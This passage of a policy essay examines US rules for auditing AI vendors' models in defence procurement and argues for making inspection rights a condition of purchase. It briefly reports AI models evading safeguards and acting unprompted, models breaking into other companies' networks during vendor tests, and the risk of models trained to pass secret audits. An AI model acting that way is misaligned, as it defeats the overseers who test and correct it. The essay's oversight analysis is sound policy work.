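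A contractor does not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of a fully open model. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the developer of such a model must publish its training code and data as well as its weights. Open-weight models do not get this exemption, so developers have a small incentive to publish their training data, which could help auditors, who often lack it.

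### The White House memo and the Pentagon's templates

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour "ideological dogmas". According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company that supplies another developer's model may have to disclose the classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters it has added. These disclosures cover more of the system than those in most of the other texts. But they are meant to check the model's truthfulness and neutrality, so a vendor could comply without revealing how often its model mistakes lorries for launchers.

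The memo has a strong remedy on paper. It calls for agencies to treat compliance as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem.

However, M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, military command and weapons systems. It only encourages agencies to follow its terms for those systems where practicable. Maven would almost certainly be exempt, while a chatbot for the Pentagon's payroll staff would be covered. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI partly fills this gap. Besides its rule against unapproved modifications, it bars national security agencies from using AI to embed ideological bias, according to ML Strategies (2026).

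On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers three templates for applying M-26-04. They cover how to choose what a vendor must disclose and how to word solicitations and contracts. Buyers may ask for acceptable use policies and model documentation, MeriTalk reports. Depending on the use and the risk, they may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A vendor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an answer that appears to violate the principles. The terms are meant to be material contract requirements, which gives the department grounds to act if the vendor doesn't make the required corrections.

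The deadline of fifteen business days requires only a response and does not require a repair. That may be fast enough for a chatbot that gives a slanted account of an election, but it is too slow for a system that has started to label farm lorries as launchers. Defence organisations may adapt the wording to each purchase, so a programme office could set a shorter deadline for urgent faults. It is unclear whether the templates apply to national security systems.

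According to one template, the information available will depend on the contractor's role and its relationship with the developer. An integrator with little access to the developer's records may therefore be able to supply only limited documentation on the model itself.

### The defence authorisation acts

The defence authorisation act for 2026 mostly places duties on the Pentagon rather than on vendors. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a framework of security requirements for AI contractors, who would have to follow it once their contracts included it. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. Neither section by itself entitles that team to a vendor's model weights.

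Section 1532 bans the department from using or buying AI from certain companies and countries, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Officials can enforce such a ban without examining a model, but it does not reveal faults in models from permitted suppliers.

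Congress had not agreed on a final text of the 2027 act by early December 2026. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The committee's version also had a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate bill, S. 4784, would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).

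As MeriTalk describes them, these provisions organise the department's own work and do not open vendors' models to testers. The right-to-repair sections would give the government broader default rights in what contractors deliver. But as Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, the Senate version does not address how those rights would extend to commercial suppliers or subcontractors. The developer of a model inside an integrator's platform could be either.

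Negotiators were still working on the bill on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator on the armed services committee, expected Congress to settle it at the same time as defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). After the November elections, Democrats were preparing to take control of both chambers. They had promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Vendors' duties could therefore come up again even if the 2027 act leaves them out.

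### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would place much more specific duties on AI vendors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the defence secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

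These companies would have to describe their security measures and report who has access to the model's weights and training. They would also report unauthorised access, theft and sabotage, as well as past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

Incidents would have shorter deadlines. A company would have to report a national security incident, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. If a company noticed on 1 March that its model gave wrong locations in one answer in 1,000, and decided on 20 March that this was material, it could report the problem as late as 27 March. If the military asked the model 2,000 questions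 a day, the military would have received about 52 wrong locations by then.

The $100 million threshold would exclude some important suppliers. A small company that trains an image detector would probably fall below it. A developer whose model reaches the military only through an integrator might have no qualifying deal of its own. Whether OpenAI is covered could depend on how the rules measure a deal's value, because the figures for its 2025 prototype deal conflict.

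Gillibrand had already introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on 2 June. It also has a 72-hour deadline for contractors to report whether anyone had accessed or altered weights or data, and a seven-day deadline for the defence secretary to then notify the armed services committees, according to PolicyRisk. That would give Congress information it might not get from a contract between the Pentagon and a vendor.

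Some House members favoured a lighter approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed in June, would have the Pentagon publish guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting espionage. It specifies that companies would not have to follow the guidance.

### Reporting by a vendor and inspection by a government

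Under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, the government learns what the vendor knows and chooses to report. In an inspection, government testers, or people working for them, examine the system themselves. Suppose a vendor certifies that 40 employees can access a model's weights, but an inspector checks the server and finds 52 accounts with access, nine of them belonging to former employees and three to automated programs. The vendor may have compiled its list honestly from staff records, but the government would not have learned about the other 12 accounts from the report.

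Reporting deadlines that start when a vendor discovers a problem have a similar weakness. A vendor can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, and it will have few faults to disclose if it rarely looks for them. Penalties for false reports would not help with problems the vendor doesn't know about.

Inspections cannot replace reports. A developer knows about failures during training that no outside tester would think to look for, and it can report a theft long before the next inspection. The access list would help an inspector decide which accounts to check first. A good law would require both reports and inspections, and let inspectors compare the reports with the vendor's own logs.

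The table compares what each text would provide. The two bills in the last rows are not law.

| Text | Parts of the system it covers | Inspection or disclosure | Who may use it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GSA draft, now superseded | AI system as configured for the government | Black-box tests; existing documents on request | Agencies buying through GSA | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; some decommissioning costs |
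| GSA clause in force | Language model and a summary of its recorded steps | Black-box tests; notices of changes and incidents | Agencies buying through GSA | Suspension at any time; capped decommissioning costs |
| M-26-04 and Pentagon templates | Language model, including added prompts, filters and fine-tuning | Disclosure | Agencies; the memo exempts national security systems | Under the templates, a response within 15 business days; possible termination |
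| 2026 defence act | Security of AI systems; models the department uses | Assessment by the department, with access depending on contracts | The Pentagon | Depends on contract terms |
| House 2027 bill | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A reporting programme | The Pentagon | Tracking and repair |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Access to weights and training; security; incidents | Disclosure | The Pentagon | Depends on later regulations and existing law |

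None of these texts clearly entitles an auditor to see the decision threshold in a targeting system. GSA's first draft came closest. It required vendors to provide documents covering the system's "operational parameters", which could include a default threshold, but an auditor would learn only the vendor's setting and not any later change by a military user.

### The case for making audit rights a condition of purchase

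A stronger rule would bar the Pentagon from buying an AI system unless the vendor agreed to let the government inspect it. It would have to cover other transaction agreements as well as standard contracts, and developers that supply a model through an integrator. Otherwise vendors could avoid the rule by choosing a different type of deal.

Tillipman provides much of the argument for such a rule. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, she argues that the public debate over vendors' restrictions missed a more serious failure, the government's inability to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards. She also points out that the administration is removing default rules from federal purchasing and relying more on individual deals, so she expects more to depend on the terms the parties negotiate. If a contract leaves out audit rights, there may be no general rule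 that provides them.

Her argument also suggests putting the condition in a statute rather than in each contract. A contract binds only the companies and officials who sign it, and they can change it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days of their February agreement. A statute would be harder to abandon under pressure. It would also apply to every vendor, so a company that opened its model to auditors would not lose the sale to a competitor that refused. And the government would obtain the right before it depended on the product, which it failed to do with the F-35.

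Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, offers a different reason. She told Biddle that AI companies' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help build safeguards after they disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Her argument holds even if vendors are honest, because a company that profits from a sale has less reason than an independent assessor to look for faults that might prevent it.

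### Objections and replies

Hegseth's January memorandum treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning a model that doesn't behave quite as intended. If an audit delayed a better detector by two months during a war, soldiers might die for lack of it. But the condition can require a vendor to grant access without requiring the government to finish a full audit before first use. GSA's first draft suggests one way to do this, by keeping the old and new versions available together for 30 days. If a vendor released a major version every 12 weeks, the military would use the previous version for a little over a third of the time while it tested the new one. Commanders could get urgent exceptions, but someone outside the programme should approve them and set an end date, because they may otherwise become routine.

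The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes giving the government broad default rights in contractors' deliverables and argues that intellectual property rights make continued investment possible. An inspection right would take much less from a company, because an auditor needs to run experiments and report the results but doesn't need a licence to copy the model or give it to a competitor. She could work on the vendor's premises, using a system that lets her test the weights without removing them. The vendor could ask her to leave trade secrets, such as a training recipe, out of the report, but should not be able to remove a finding.

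Companies may also fear that audit reports will become public. Officials redacted some of the AI contract documents released to The Intercept to protect corporate confidentiality, and they could redact audit reports too. It is harder to stop an auditor from taking her knowledge of one company's methods to a later job at another. A contract could bar her from joining a competitor for a year or two, but that would make auditing jobs less attractive.

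Every additional copy of the weights gives a thief another target. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of *n* copies would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 4.9 per cent for five copies and 18 per cent for 20. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a determined foreign intelligence service might have a much higher chance of success. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) warns that foreign adversaries are already trying to steal American models, and also warns of distillation attacks, which use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Even query access for auditors therefore carries some risk.

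Auditors can inspect a model on the vendor's premises without making another copy, and the vendor can limit how much data leaves the room. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so copying it at a limit of one gigabyte a day would take almost three years. If the military already holds a copy on a classified network, as Anthropic says it does with Claude Gov, testers can use that copy. More people would still have access, so the access list that the Banks-Gillibrand bill would require for employees should also include the auditors. An audit that finds 12 forgotten accounts may reduce the risk of theft more than the auditor's access increases it.

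The vendor's premises are a poor place to ask the model secret military questions, because the vendor could record them. Auditors could experiment on the weights there with unclassified material, then run the secret tests on the classified network. They would need to compare hashes to confirm that both places had the same model.

A large AI developer could respond to an inspection requirement by declining to sell to the military, since it has many other customers. The Chamber warned that another provision in the Senate bill, a restriction on share buybacks, could drive companies out of defence work. If the developer of the best model refused to sell, the military would have to use a worse one, and passing an audit would not make that model more effective against an enemy.

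The government can reduce the risk of losing vendors by matching the inspection to the use. Automated tests might be enough for a model that drafts travel forms, but inspectors would need access to the weights and logs of one that helps choose targets. The government could also pay vendors for the time they spend on inspections. It has some bargaining power, because eight companies agreed in May 2026 to work on its classified networks. These measures would probably keep some reluctant vendors, but not all. For a model that proposes targets, the government should be willing to lose a vendor that won't allow inspection, because without it the government would have little protection beyond black-box tests and the vendor's assurances.

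Qualified auditors are scarce, and an inspection right is of little use without them. Suppose eight developers each release four major versions a year, and each version takes four people six weeks to audit. That is 768 weeks of work, or about 17 people working 46 weeks a year. A department that spends hundreds of billions of dollars could find 17 such people, but the estimate covers only the base models. Auditing every integrator's prompts and data connections would take more work.

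Outside firms with security clearances could do some of this auditing, and agencies that use the same version of a model could share one audit. Automated tests like those in the GSA clause could flag the changes that need expert review. Using a third party may also reassure a vendor that distrusts the military. The government should choose and pay the firm to keep it independent of the vendor.

**Government leverage over content.** A right to test a model could let officials control the opinions in its answers. The final GSA clause could allow this, since the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. Earlier drafts would have gone further by banning vendors from building partisan or ideological judgments into their models' answers. A company might change its model for ordinary customers too, because maintaining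 a separate government version is expensive. The fear is plausible, since a federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech.

A narrower audit clause could prevent some of this by listing what auditors may test, such as accuracy on military tasks, refusals, security and unannounced changes, and by excluding political opinions unrelated to the job. It would also give the government no power to order retraining. GSA's first draft contained a limited version of that protection. Under that draft, the vendor's own policies could not justify a refusal to answer, but this rule did not require anyone to change the weights.

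Auditors need to keep their test questions secret so that vendors cannot train a model to pass, but that secrecy could also let officials hide political questions among them. A third party with security clearance could hold the questions, confirm that they fall within the agreed subjects, and let the vendor challenge a failed result before an independent reviewer. The government could still cancel the contract and state another reason, and the vendor would have to prove in court that the real reason was political.
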